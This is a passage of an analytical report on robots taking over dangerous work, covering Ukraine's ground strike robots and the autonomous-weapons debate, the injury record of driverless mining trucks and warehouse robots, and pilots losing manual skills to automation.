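Military units count the lives saved by robots in different ways. NC13, the 3rd Assault Brigade's strike robot unit, claims to have saved 6,000. In *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026), its commander, Mykola Zinkevych, explains that this is the number of people the robots replaced on strike missions. Destroying a dugout might need up to eight soldiers, and the unit sent two explosive robots instead. The unit reports more than 60 assaults and special operations, 103 sabotage missions and over 400 strikes. Eight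 people for each of those would make about 4,500, so either the larger operations replaced many more than eight people each or the total is too high. Another company, described by RBC-Ukraine, counts the 38 robots it has lost as 38 lives saved.

Replacing a soldier on a trip saves a life only if the soldier would have gone and would have died. A better estimate would multiply three numbers:

deaths averted = trips people would otherwise have made × soldiers per trip × chance that each would have died

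Nobody outside the army can fill in these numbers with confidence. The table below takes October's 31,398 missions and assumes two soldiers per trip.

| Chance of death per soldier per trip | Deaths averted if people would have made every trip | Deaths averted if they would have made half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63 | 31 |
| 1% | 628 | 314 |
| 3% | 1,884 | 942 |

Even the lowest figure is a good result for one month, and the highest would matter to the course of the war. All are far below 31,398. The estimate leaves out wounded soldiers who lived because a robot reached them, and soldiers who held out because supplies arrived. It also doesn't account for ground robots sometimes replacing other machines, since heavy aerial drones already deliver almost all the food, ammunition and water to some forward positions.

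### From carrying food to assaulting positions

Zinkevych began the war as a driver and medic, then fought as an infantryman and led assault groups. Around May 2024 his battalion commander moved him to ground robots. His team worked on supply and evacuation until the summer of 2025, then switched entirely to strike missions. Its first two large operations were the 45-day defence and an assault in which robots and drones captured ground and took prisoners without infantry. Another Ukrainian formation, Khartiia, had already carried out an operation using only robots in late 2024.

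The Week, citing the New York Times, describes an attack by ground robots in the summer of 2025. Several robots approached a Russian stronghold, each carrying about 30 kilograms of explosive. One drove in and exploded while the others waited, and several soldiers surrendered. In September 2025 the Third Army Corps announced a company of assault robots, according to NV's *Third Army Corps forms assault robot company* (2025). By the autumn of 2026 NC13 was dropping explosive robots from bomber drones during an offensive.

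Robots that carried ammunition needed little change to carry bombs. The same chassis, radio link and operator's skills served for both, as they did for the police robot in Dallas, but the job changed from supplying people to killing them. The units made this change openly and for a military purpose. Their experience with supply runs made the attacks possible, and the army did not have to make the case for armed robots from scratch.

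Safety and a shortage of soldiers were both motives for using ground robots. In *'Robots don't bleed'*, by Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, Zinkevych said that human life is priceless, and that Ukraine would never have more soldiers than Russia and needed technology to make up the difference. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that front-line units often have 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, and that in some sectors at most a dozen fighters hold five to ten kilometres. About 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave in January 2026.

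The shortage of soldiers also explains the targets for replacing them with robots. Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* reports that Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, wants to replace about a third of its front-line troops by the end of 2026. He has suggested that the share could eventually reach 80%, according to the Lowy Institute. A commander who is short of people needs to know how many soldiers robots can replace. If safety were his only concern, he would start with the deadliest tasks and need no quota.

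But robots may free fewer soldiers than the quota suggests. Each needs operators, mechanics and often a drone crew, and one medical battalion's team has three people working on its evacuation runs. A deputy commander of NC13 told Reuters that ground robots struggle with obstacles and cannot clear a trench or a building as infantry can. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) likewise predicts that they will have the greatest effect in supporting roles. The robots' clearest advantage is that an operator in a cellar several kilometres back is more likely to survive than a soldier at the front.

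### Whether safer soldiers make war easier

People who insure a house may take less care to prevent a fire. Economists call this moral hazard, and critics of military robots see a similar problem in war. If a government expects fewer of its own soldiers to die, it may start wars more readily, let them run longer, or spread them to new places. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued for arms control for robotic weapons partly for this reason. Michael Walzer, who defends a soldier's duty to accept some risk for the sake of civilians, worried that armed drones make killing so easy that governments will keep relaxing their standards for it.

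The argument that robots make it too easy to go to war depends on two uncertain assumptions, that fear of casualties restrains governments and that the wars it prevents are mostly bad ones. Russia's leaders invaded Ukraine in 2022 and persisted through enormous losses, so the fear did not restrain them much. It might still restrain an elected government considering a war that its voters care little about. Some of the wars it prevents would also be rescues, since a government unwilling to risk a hundred soldiers to stop a massacre might be willing to send robots.

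The war in Ukraine offers evidence on whether robots make fighting easier to continue and extend, but not on whether they make wars easier to start, because Ukraine did not start this one. Reuters suggests that robots could make commanders more open to daring operations that would once have meant heavy losses. NC13 sent robots on 103 sabotage missions into the Russian rear, and commanders seem unlikely to have ordered soldiers on all of them.

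This creates a difficulty for the official claims, because the more missions a commander counts as new opportunities, the fewer can count as saving lives. The robots saved lives only on missions that soldiers would otherwise have gone on. Where soldiers would have stayed in their dugouts, the robots saved nobody and added to the number of attacks.

More attacks are not necessarily bad, and philosophers disagree about how to judge them. Walzer holds that soldiers on both sides have the same right to fight, whoever began the war, so long as they spare civilians. Jeff McMahan's *Killing in War* (2009) rejects this, arguing that soldiers who defend their country against wrongful aggression keep their right not to be killed, while soldiers who carry out the aggression make themselves liable to attack. On that view, a robot that protects a Ukrainian soldier prevents a wrong, while one that protects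 a Russian soldier helps a wrongful invasion continue.

Ukraine's robots may well prolong the war by allowing a short-handed army to hold on. On McMahan's view, that would not count against them if the likely alternative were defeat and occupation, though the cause would still have to justify the added deaths. Walzer could reach much the same conclusion, since he also thinks states may resist aggression. His objection to riskless war, which arose over Kosovo, barely applies to Ukraine's soldiers, who face grave risks even with robots.

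Ground robots will not stay with defenders, however. Ukraine says it hit 4,073 Russian ground robots between 1 January and 23 November 2026, according to Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026). Zelensky has toured the Gulf states offering Ukraine's drone expertise in return for support. A buyer that has never been invaded gets the technology without the circumstances that justified it. The threshold argument is therefore a weak criticism of Ukraine but a much stronger reason to worry about the armies that copy it.

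### Risk to civilians and to the wounded

Replacing soldiers with robots may shift danger onto civilians. A robot carrying water poses little threat to anyone, but an armed one could, because its operator has a narrow view and cannot hear voices or question someone at the roadside. Reuters watched NC13's operators spray a line of trees with machine-gun fire while relying on a black-and-white video feed. Infantry also fire into tree lines, and do so in fear for their lives, so the robot is not obviously worse. Comparing them would require counting the civilians harmed by robots and by soldiers on similar missions, as Ord recommended for aerial drones.

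Ukraine's circumstances probably make its forces more careful than most. They fight largely on their own territory, and the civilians nearby are their fellow citizens. An official quoted by Small Wars Journal said ground robots are not allowed to decide to strike because children and elderly people are present. Ukrainian forces have also used robots to rescue civilians. In April 2026 the Third Army Corps used one to bring out a 77-year-old woman. An army fighting abroad would have less reason to take such care, and voters at home would be less likely to hear about its mistakes.

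McMahan argues that soldiers on a humanitarian mission may sometimes leave part of the risk with the people they are rescuing, because those people stand to benefit. That might justify a Ukrainian commander in sending a robot into a Ukrainian village even if it is slightly worse than a patrol at telling combatants from civilians. The argument would not apply to people who gain nothing from the mission, such as civilians across the Russian border. Even in the village it needs limits, since the residents never agreed to take on the risk.

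Evacuating wounded soldiers by robot shifts some of the risk from the stretcher bearers to the casualty. A stretcher party can treat the casualty, change course and take cover, whereas a casualty on a robot travels alone. Some evacuation robots are closed capsules that stop shrapnel but are hard to climb out of, and others are open cradles that a conscious soldier can leave. A passenger in a capsule depends entirely on the operator and cannot take control if the link fails. A robot can still be the best choice, particularly when sending a stretcher party would be suicidal. But the rescuers' safety cannot be the only measure of success, because the patient suffers the consequences if the robot breaks down.

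### Responsibility for a machine's killing

Responsibility for a remotely controlled weapon works much as it does for a rifle. The operator who fires it and the commander who gives the order can both be held responsible. Sparrow's 2007 article *Killer Robots* is about weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines one that bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender, and asks whom we could hold responsible.

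Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be blamed. The programmers could not foresee every choice of a machine built to decide for itself. The commander did not make those choices, and nobody could control them, so blaming the commander would be unfair. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concludes that nobody could fairly take the blame, and that using such weapons is wrong because a just war requires someone to answer for each death.

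Simpson and Müller, who put the fair distribution of risk ahead of blame, answer with a comparison to engineering. Engineers cannot promise that a bridge will never fail, so a public authority sets a tolerance, the rate of failure that society will accept. If a robot kills wrongly more often than its tolerance allows, someone built, tested or used it badly and deserves blame. If it stays within the tolerance, a wrongful death may be nobody's fault, as with a rare reaction to a properly approved medicine. The authority still has to justify the tolerance to the people who bear the risk, who in the case of weapons are above all civilians.

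This is a good reply to Sparrow in principle, because we already accept deaths without a culprit in other fields. But it depends on a regulator that can test the machines, which the war in Ukraine shows would be hard. Dozens of firms build hundreds of variants, and an officer told LB.ua that most manufacturers are garage-sized. Soldiers modify the robots in front-line workshops and Russian tactics change within months, so a failure rate measured in spring might be wrong by autumn. An army at war has good reasons to accept imperfect supply robots quickly, but it doesn't follow that it could set a trustworthy tolerance for errors by machines that choose whom to shoot.

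Sparrow's example is also closer to real events than it was in 2007. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian robots, and an operator watching the camera saw their raised hands and held fire. A robot that chose its own targets would have to recognise surrender through smoke, at night, or when a man was too badly hurt to raise his arms.

### The decision to kill at the United Nations

For more than a decade, governments have discussed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that whoever activates such a weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where. A remotely operated machine falls outside the definition of these weapons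 if a person selects the targets and decides whether to attack, so nearly all of Ukraine's ground robots would too.

The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on the 21st. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, and decisions need consensus. Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, LB.ua reports in *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

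The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restrictions on the rest. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign urged states to act before armies come to rely on such weapons. Their worry about timing is reasonable, because armies rarely give up a weapon that works.

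Zinkevych, who has done as much as anyone to put robots into battle, insists that a person must always make the final decision, because he doubts that software could reliably tell friend from foe. That is one commander's view, and jamming makes it harder to maintain. Units want robots that can keep driving when the link to the operator fails. An armed robot that does so may meet the enemy when its operator cannot fire, and the army must then either accept that the gun won't be used or let software fire it. Letting a supply robot continue without a link helps protect the people waiting for it, but applying the same reasoning to an armed robot would give software the decision to kill. The experts in Geneva have until 2028 to propose a rule against that.

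## Driverless trucks in mines and robots in warehouses

By 2026, surface mines had used driverless vehicles for more than ten years, while on the Ukrainian front they were still a novelty. Driverless trucks carry ore and waste rock out of open pits, and a crash between two of them hurts no one. Warehouses have bought even more robots, but people still work beside them, picking goods from shelves that the robots bring. Both industries keep injury records, which make it possible to compare workers who left the hazard with workers who stayed near it.

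### How a driverless haul truck works

A haul truck can weigh 400 tonnes. Western Australia, where companies dig iron ore from open pits, had five fatal haul truck incidents between 2000 and 2012. Drivers also spend long shifts in a cab that jolts over rough roads and shakes each time an excavator drops rock into the tray.

A driverless truck follows a digital map. *Autonomous mining through cooperative driving and operations enabled by parallel intelligence* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes the system at Yimin, an open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia. Its map combines a three-dimensional scan of the pit, the height of the ground, and the outlines of roads and work areas. The truck locates itself on the map with satellite positioning and motion sensors. It detects obstacles with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Dispatch software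 gives it a job and a route. The truck queues at the excavator, reverses to a point beside the bucket, takes its load, drives to the dump and tips it out.

To stop driverless trucks from hitting each other, the control system reserves a stretch of road for one truck at a time. Vehicles with people in them, such as graders, pickups and the water carts that keep down dust, use the same roads. Each of these vehicles has a screen showing where the driverless trucks are and which stretches are reserved for them. It also transmits its position, and the system sets a zone around it that the driverless trucks may not enter. A worker who needs to get out and inspect something can close an area to the trucks electronically, but has to remember to do it. A driverless truck stops if it loses its connection to the wireless network.

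Controllers supervise the fleet from a room that may be far away. Rio Tinto's control room is near Perth Airport, more than 1,500 kilometres from its mines (Evans, *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*). The trucks steer and brake without human approval, while people decide where the roads run, which areas are closed and how fast trucks may go on wet ground.

Remote control would also have taken drivers out of the cabs, but each truck would still have needed one. Software can cost less than remote control, and it can also be safer if it avoids the mistakes that drivers make. Assessing the trucks' safety therefore means using incident records to find out both how much workers gained from being out of the truck and whether the software drives better than they did.

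### The safety record in mines

The most detailed evidence comes from BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia, which switched from human drivers to driverless trucks. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (*World Safety Journal*, 2022) collected all 998 haul truck incidents in the mine's database for the financial years 2014 to 2018. They read each report to see whether a person or a computer was driving and what had gone wrong. The table below gives injury rates calculated from their counts.

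| Jimblebar, financial years 2014–2018 | Trucks with drivers | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Incidents per million hours driven | 968 | 866 |
| Injuries to drivers or technicians | 136 | 3 |
| Injuries per million hours driven | 233 | 6 |
| Failures to give way to another truck | 74 | 0 |
| Trucks sliding or drifting out of lane | 20 | 190 |

Driverless trucks had only 11% fewer incidents per hour than trucks with drivers, but injuries fell by 97%, so most of the gain came from taking people out of the cab. The software removed some errors, such as failing to give way, and the most common hazard, lack of driver awareness. But it made other errors more often. On wet roads, where a driver would see the water and slow down, the trucks relied on traction control and on somebody setting a lower speed limit. They also could not tell a tumbleweed from a road divider,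 and might brake hard for either and slide out of lane.

The same study's better-known figure is a 91% fall in the mine's rate of truck incidents. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, cite it as evidence that driverless haulage is safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the comparison of injuries. As driverless trucks arrived, the rate rose from 589 incidents per million hours in 2014 to 858, fell to 724 and 540 over the next two years, and then dropped to 51 in 2018. The study did not compare the mine with a similar one that kept its drivers, so anything else that changed in 2018 could have contributed to the drop.

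The yearly rates also conflict with the paper's average of 921 for the whole period, which is higher than the rate for any single year. The two calculations must have used different hours or different incidents. The fall in injuries is too large for a mistake of this kind to account for it. Even if the driverless trucks had driven only a fifth of the recorded hours, their injury rate would still have been about an eighth of the rate with drivers.

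Pascoe and colleagues also found that staff had filed many of the driverless incidents under "financial" rather than "safety", since damage to a truck with nobody in it seems to be only a repair expense. A search of the safety records alone would have missed them. These incidents matter because a truck that slides out of its lane on an empty road could do the same next to a pickup with people in it.

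In a different comparison, BHP executive Brandon Craig told investors that Jimblebar had 75% fewer collision incidents than the company's mines without driverless trucks, according to AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents*. This gap is much wider than 11% partly because it counts only collisions and leaves out harmless lane drifts. But mines differ in their roads and traffic, and Craig was explaining why BHP was buying more of the trucks.

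The Yimin study is often cited as evidence for driverless mining, but it mainly measured output. Chen and colleagues ran five trucks, each with a load capacity of 220 tonnes, alongside an electric shovel and a bulldozer. They also put dummies and people in a truck's path at a test field, and it stopped or steered around them. Their only report on accidents in ordinary operation is that the system covered 4.1 million kilometres in more than 30 mines "without any major accidents". They do not compare injuries with those at mines that use drivers. Their affiliations include a company, Waytous.

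Caterpillar claims that its driverless trucks have driven 90 million miles without a lost-time injury, according to OpenAutonomy's *When Robots Collide* (2025), an article on a site that promotes the technology. A lost-time injury is one that keeps somebody off work, so the claim doesn't cover lesser injuries or near misses. The count is Caterpillar's own and may well be true, but two incidents in Western Australia show how much a record without serious injuries can leave out.

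### An intersection that existed only in the software

One night in August 2014, a control room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop to position it under an excavator's bucket. The intersection was in the control system, but nobody had put up signs or marked it on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart had no reason to expect a turn there, recognised the truck's path late and tried to get clear. The vehicles collided, badly damaging the truck and causing the cart driver minor injuries, according to *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* from WorkSafe WA, Western Australia's workplace safety regulator.

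The truck detected the cart, but it was travelling at about 40 kilometres an hour and could not stop in time. It had followed its instructions correctly. WorkSafe WA traced the collision partly to poor procedures for changing roads in the control system, which allowed a new loop to go into use before anyone had told nearby drivers.

The cart also had a screen showing the truck's path, but the cart's driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. A screen is a weak safeguard on a dark road because the driver has to look away from the road to read it. In a later near miss that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe, a pickup driver came within about four metres of a driverless truck while concentrating on a screen mounted between the front seats. A better safeguard would be to stop anyone from opening a road in the software until somebody in the pit confirmed it was marked on the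 ground.

### The trucks that moved off

In December 2019 a trailer providing wireless coverage at another open pit failed. Two driverless trucks stopped, as they should when communications fail, and the mine sent two operators to drive them away by hand. Staff believed every truck in the area had lost its connection and could not restart, so they gave instructions to deactivate the other vehicles nearby.

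They were wrong about the two trucks, which were still connected. The trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost communications, and the system had drawn a safety bubble around those vehicles. When somebody deactivated the last of them, the bubble disappeared. The trucks' path was now clear, so they resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward while the operators were trying to board. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other stepped out of the way as the truck drove past.

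WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* explains that the trucks were in "exception" mode, a temporary stop, and that nobody should approach a truck until it is in "suspended" mode. Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the operators did not look at them. The regulator thought that earlier network failures might have made the operators less alert to the danger. It also criticised the mine for letting people override critical safety controls, and noted that the trucks could not detect a person about to climb aboard.

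No machine malfunctioned after the trailer failed, and each person's action made sense given what they believed. If a driver had been aboard, a person on the ground could have asked whether the truck was about to move. The operators instead had to infer it from the state of a network, a bubble they could not see and a small light. This was a failure of human agency in a practical sense, because the operators were sent to take back control of the trucks and had the authority to do so, but misunderstood what they were taking over from.

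The details of these incidents were unusual, but confusion between people and trucks is common. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues sorted 53 incidents with driverless trucks that the state published between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a person aboard crossed into a truck's reserved path, and seven of those ended in a collision. In ten, a truck lost its grip on a wet road, and in two of those it hit another driverless truck, which endangered nobody. In another incident, lightning struck an empty truck and a tyre exploded, damaging the cab where a driver would have been sitting.

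One of the near misses suggests that workers were relying on the trucks too much. A pickup driver entered an intersection while a driverless truck was turning there and passed less than ten metres in front of it. The truck braked, and the pickup driver did not report the incident. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver saw the truck and trusted it to stop. If so, the driver was relying on a machine that could not always stop on a wet road. Drivers would be less likely to take that risk in front of a truck with a tired driver, so automatic braking may have encouraged the dangerous driving it was meant to protect against.

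### Warehouse robots and the people beside them

American warehouses report 5.5 injuries and illnesses a year for every 100 employees, about twice the rate for private industry as a whole, according to Occupational Health & Safety (2026). Workers get hurt by lifting, bending, reaching and walking for ten hours at a time, and by forklifts in narrow aisles.

In an older Amazon warehouse, workers walk the aisles to collect the goods for each order. In a robotic one, low wheeled robots carry tall shelf units to workers who stay at a station and pick out the items. The robots move in a fenced area, but people sometimes have to go in. Fortune (2019) described a worker whose job was to enter the enclosure to pick up a fallen toy or clear a traffic jam, wearing a belt that made nearby robots halt and others slow down. The belt works much like the safety bubble in a mine. Most injuries, though, happen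 outside the fence, where people work at a speed the robots make possible.

Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, studied yearly injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. They counted an injury as severe if the worker missed days of work. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, and 77% more non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain, for which a worker may move to light duties.

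Whether total injuries rose depends on how common each kind was before the robots arrived, which the percentages don't show. Suppose a warehouse had four severe and four non-severe injuries a year per 100 workers. After robots arrived, it would have 2.4 severe and 7.1 non-severe, so the total would rise from 8 to 9.5. If it had started with six severe and two non-severe, the total would fall from 8 to about 7.1. The total would stay the same if non-severe injuries had made up about a third of it at the start. Most people would rather a workforce had two sprained wrists than one broken hip, but a strain that never heals can end a career without being counted as severe.

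Speed is the most likely reason for the extra strains. Workers in robotic warehouses wrote online that the job was less exhausting, but some reported picking targets two to three times as high as in older warehouses, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). If the pick rate rises to 2.5 times its old level and non-severe injuries rise by 77%, the risk per item falls by about 30%, because 1.77 ÷ 2.5 is 0.71. Each pick is safer, perhaps because the shelf comes to the worker, but workers make so many more picks that their risk per shift rises. The robots also ended the long walks between shelves, which gave workers sore feet but rested their arms and shoulders.

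Ravindran and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at the busiest weeks of the year, such as Black Friday and Amazon's Prime Day sale. They compared sprains and strains with cuts, bruises and fractures in robotic and older warehouses, during busy and quiet periods. In the busy periods, sprains and strains rose relatively more in the robotic warehouses. Because the robots are there all year, a rise concentrated in busy periods suggests that the cause is the pace of work rather than something constant, such as the layout of the building.

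Whether an injury counts as severe also depends on how managers treat the injured worker. If a warehouse finds a seated job for someone with a bad back who would once have stayed at home, the same injury counts as non-severe. Robotic warehouses may offer more such jobs, in which case the figures would overstate both the fall in severe injuries and the rise in non-severe ones. That could not be the whole explanation, because reclassifying injuries would not make strains rise during sales.

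A union coalition's report seems to show the opposite. It found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic warehouses in 2019, 54% more than at the company's other warehouses, according to OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers*. But the coalition counted injuries that put workers on light or restricted duty as serious, S&P Global explains, while Ravindran and colleagues classed them as non-severe. Both findings can be true if robots prevented falls and fractures but caused more strains that put workers on light duty. The coalition also compared different warehouses in a single year without accounting for other differences between them, so its 54% figure is weaker evidence of the robots' effect.

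### Robots in factories

Industrial robots in factories weld, lift and stamp, usually at a distance from people, so they are more like the driverless trucks than Amazon's robots. The evidence on injuries is mostly favourable. The best-known American study, *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022), used injury records that the federal safety regulator collected from about 80,000 workplaces a year between 2005 and 2011. An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 1.8. In manufacturing, it was associated with 1.75 fewer injuries.

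The study measured robot exposure by area because the researchers had robot counts by industry and not by factory. Robots are concentrated in manufacturing, which employed roughly a tenth of American workers. If nearly all the robots were there, an average of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers in an area means about 13 per 1,000 in its factories. Preventing 12 injuries per 1,000 workers then works out to about 0.9 injuries per robot each year, which is more plausible than the nine implied by the area average. It is still high, so some of the fall in injuries may reflect other changes in the areas that were installing robots. The sample also leaned towards dangerous plants, where a robot has more injuries to prevent.

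Gihleb and colleagues found harm outside the factory too. The same increase in robots was associated with 10.5% more deaths from drugs and alcohol in the surrounding area, and people there reported 15% more days of poor mental health. The researchers attribute this to pressure on jobs. In Germany, where robots had not caused disruptive job losses, workers more exposed to robots did less physically demanding work and were 5% less likely to report a disability, with no significant effect on mental health. A safety record that covers only a plant's current employees would miss harm to people who no longer work there.

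Studies of other countries suggest that the effect depends on what the remaining workers do. In China, robots reduced accidents mainly by making existing jobs safer, and hardly at all by cutting jobs, according to VoxDev's *How robots have improved worker safety in China* (2025). *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites a South Korean study in which robots reduced compensation claims, most of all for permanent disabilities, and a Norwegian study in which they increased sick leave. In Norway, routine manual workers had more muscle and joint problems, and maintenance technicians had more injuries. This resembles the Amazon result, with fewer of the worst injuries but more strains among people who work at the machine's pace or repair it.

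Whether robots make work safer may depend on workplace rules. De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic (2025), in *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths*, studied manufacturing in the European Union from 2011 to 2019 and found that a 10% increase in robots was associated with 1.96% fewer injuries. The benefit appeared only in high-tech industries and in countries with strong protections for workers. Workers who can bargain over targets and breaks may be able to use robots to make their work easier, while others may have to pick items faster. The same increase in robots was associated with only 0.066% fewer deaths, so the case for factory robots rests far more on preventing injuries than on preventing deaths.

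### Why companies bought the machines

Mining companies bought driverless trucks for output and cost as well as for safety. At Yimin each truck could make up to 35 trips a day, against 26 with a human driver. Crews lost about two hours a day to shift changes, and recovering that time would allow about 9% more trips. The rest of the increase came from faster driving and from loading and unloading in about a tenth less time. The trucks also burned 12% less fuel per tonne. BHP told investors that its driverless haulage cost 20% less than its average in Western Australia. Penny Langford, writing for the mining publication Skillings, thinks keeping trucks busy is a more immediate benefit to mines than saving on drivers.

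By a rough calculation, preventing deaths can account for only a small part of the financial case. At the $13 million per death that American officials use, Western Australia's five fatal incidents in 13 years come to about $5 million a year. A truck that runs day and night needs about four drivers. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, replacing the drivers of 350 trucks would save $140 million a year, before the cost of software and controllers. Roughly that many trucks were already running without drivers in the state's Pilbara region by 2019. Preventing back injuries and the deaths of people in other vehicles would add to the safety benefit, but would have to add a great deal to match the savings on drivers.

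A driver who avoids a ruined back benefits whatever the company's motive, but the motive affects what the company does with a safer machine. At Yimin, the operators raised the speed limit for empty trucks from 30 to 40 kilometres an hour, which gives a truck at the limit 78% more kinetic energy. With nobody in the cab, most of the added danger falls on the people in the water carts and pickups. In an Amazon warehouse, managers can use the time saved on walking to ask for more picks. In both places the machine lowered the risk of each trip or pick, and the employer could then give up some of that safety for speed.

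A mine can run a driverless haul truck all night without hurting anyone, as long as people stay off the road, but a warehouse that speeds up its robots also makes the person at the station work faster, which adds to the physical strain. To limit that strain, employers could leave targets unchanged when they bring in robots and accept a smaller gain in output, or rotate workers between tasks. Robots that also did the picking would remove the strain, as driverless trucks did, but they would eliminate the picker's job too.

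### What happened to the drivers

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues counted 1,070 driverless haul trucks worldwide in 2022, two-thirds of them in Australia. By 2025 there were more than 3,800, and China had overtaken Australia, according to figures in Evans. Hancock Iron Ore finished converting all 78 trucks at its Roy Hill mine in late 2025. An Australian skills body expects the number of truck drivers to fall by more than 10% by 2028.

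Companies say drivers can move to the control room, and many have. At Newmont's Boddington gold mine, former drivers now supervise trucks from a screen, though some others chose to leave rather than retrain. BHP spent about A$300 million on two training centres, which also take people who have never worked in mining. But a controller looks after about 25 trucks on average, with one other person planning the work, so two people do what 25 did on each shift. Even with extra technicians in the pit, most of the driving jobs disappear.

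The new jobs are safer but not easy. One controller told Pascoe that 40 drivers used to think for themselves, and that the work was now "relentless". Controllers deal with radio calls, phone calls, sliding trucks and network failures at once. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a researcher who saw some go six hours without a break because nobody was free to take over. Mines struggle to recruit enough controllers, so the ones they have are overworked, and some leave. Controllers no longer breathe diesel fumes or risk being crushed, but they sit for 12 hours or more and are responsible for mistakes across a whole fleet.

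Controllers also lose a driver's view of the road. They don't know that a ramp is slippery unless someone in the pit tells them, and newer controllers may never have worked in a pit. Mines still need people who can drive, because when a truck stops on a ramp or loses its connection, a worker has to climb into the cab and drive it out. In 2018 a worker doing this drove into the path of a second truck, and the two collided. The restarted truck had not yet begun to broadcast its position, so the second truck could not stop in time. As more fleets convert, the workers sent to move stopped trucks will have had less practice driving, and they will be doing it when something has already gone wrong.

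## Pilots and doctors who lose skills to automation

Mine workers who get out of practice at driving face a problem that Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described decades before mines bought driverless trucks. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating a job can make the part left to people harder. One reason is skill loss, which happens when people stop using an ability because a machine does the task. Researchers have since tested parts of the argument on airline pilots and on doctors who use AI.

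### How automation makes the remaining work harder

The argument concerns industrial plants that operators run from a control room. The designer considers the operator unreliable and therefore automates as much of the job as possible, leaving the operator whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, so the hardest part of the job goes to the person the designer distrusted.

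Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new temperature smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner, and then can't easily tell whether a swinging temperature comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy corrections. Operators also take over mainly when something is wrong with the plant, which calls for more skill than usual.

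Operators also need knowledge, and people remember best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by adjusting it and seeing what happens, and classroom lessons are a poor substitute. Bainbridge noticed that former manual operators were running the automated plants of the time, and that later operators could not be expected to have the same skills. Operators must also know what the plant is doing when they take over. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but someone who answers an alarm has to act without that preparation.

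Watching the machine is no easier. Studies of vigilance show that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't guarantee attention, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Checking the computer's decisions is harder still if the company bought it because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The operator can then judge only whether a decision looks acceptable.

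Bainbridge still saw a role for automation. If shutting down is cheap and simple, the machine should do it automatically, as a driverless truck does when it loses its network connection. If a failure leaves only seconds to respond, designers need a reliable automatic response, and if they can't build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The difficult cases fall between these. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and its crew may have a few minutes to work out what is wrong. They need practice for that, but better automation gives them less of it on the job. Bainbridge suggested, as "perhaps the final irony", that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

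### Which flying skills last

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in aircraft with automated navigation. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation in turn and counted the pilots' errors. A second pilot carried out instructions but offered no advice and pointed out no problems.

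The pilots could still fly by hand, though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to move the controls) turned off. While descending towards the airport without either aid, the 16 pilots missed seven of 48 assigned speeds and five of 48 assigned heights. With the autopilot on, they missed four speeds and one height. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

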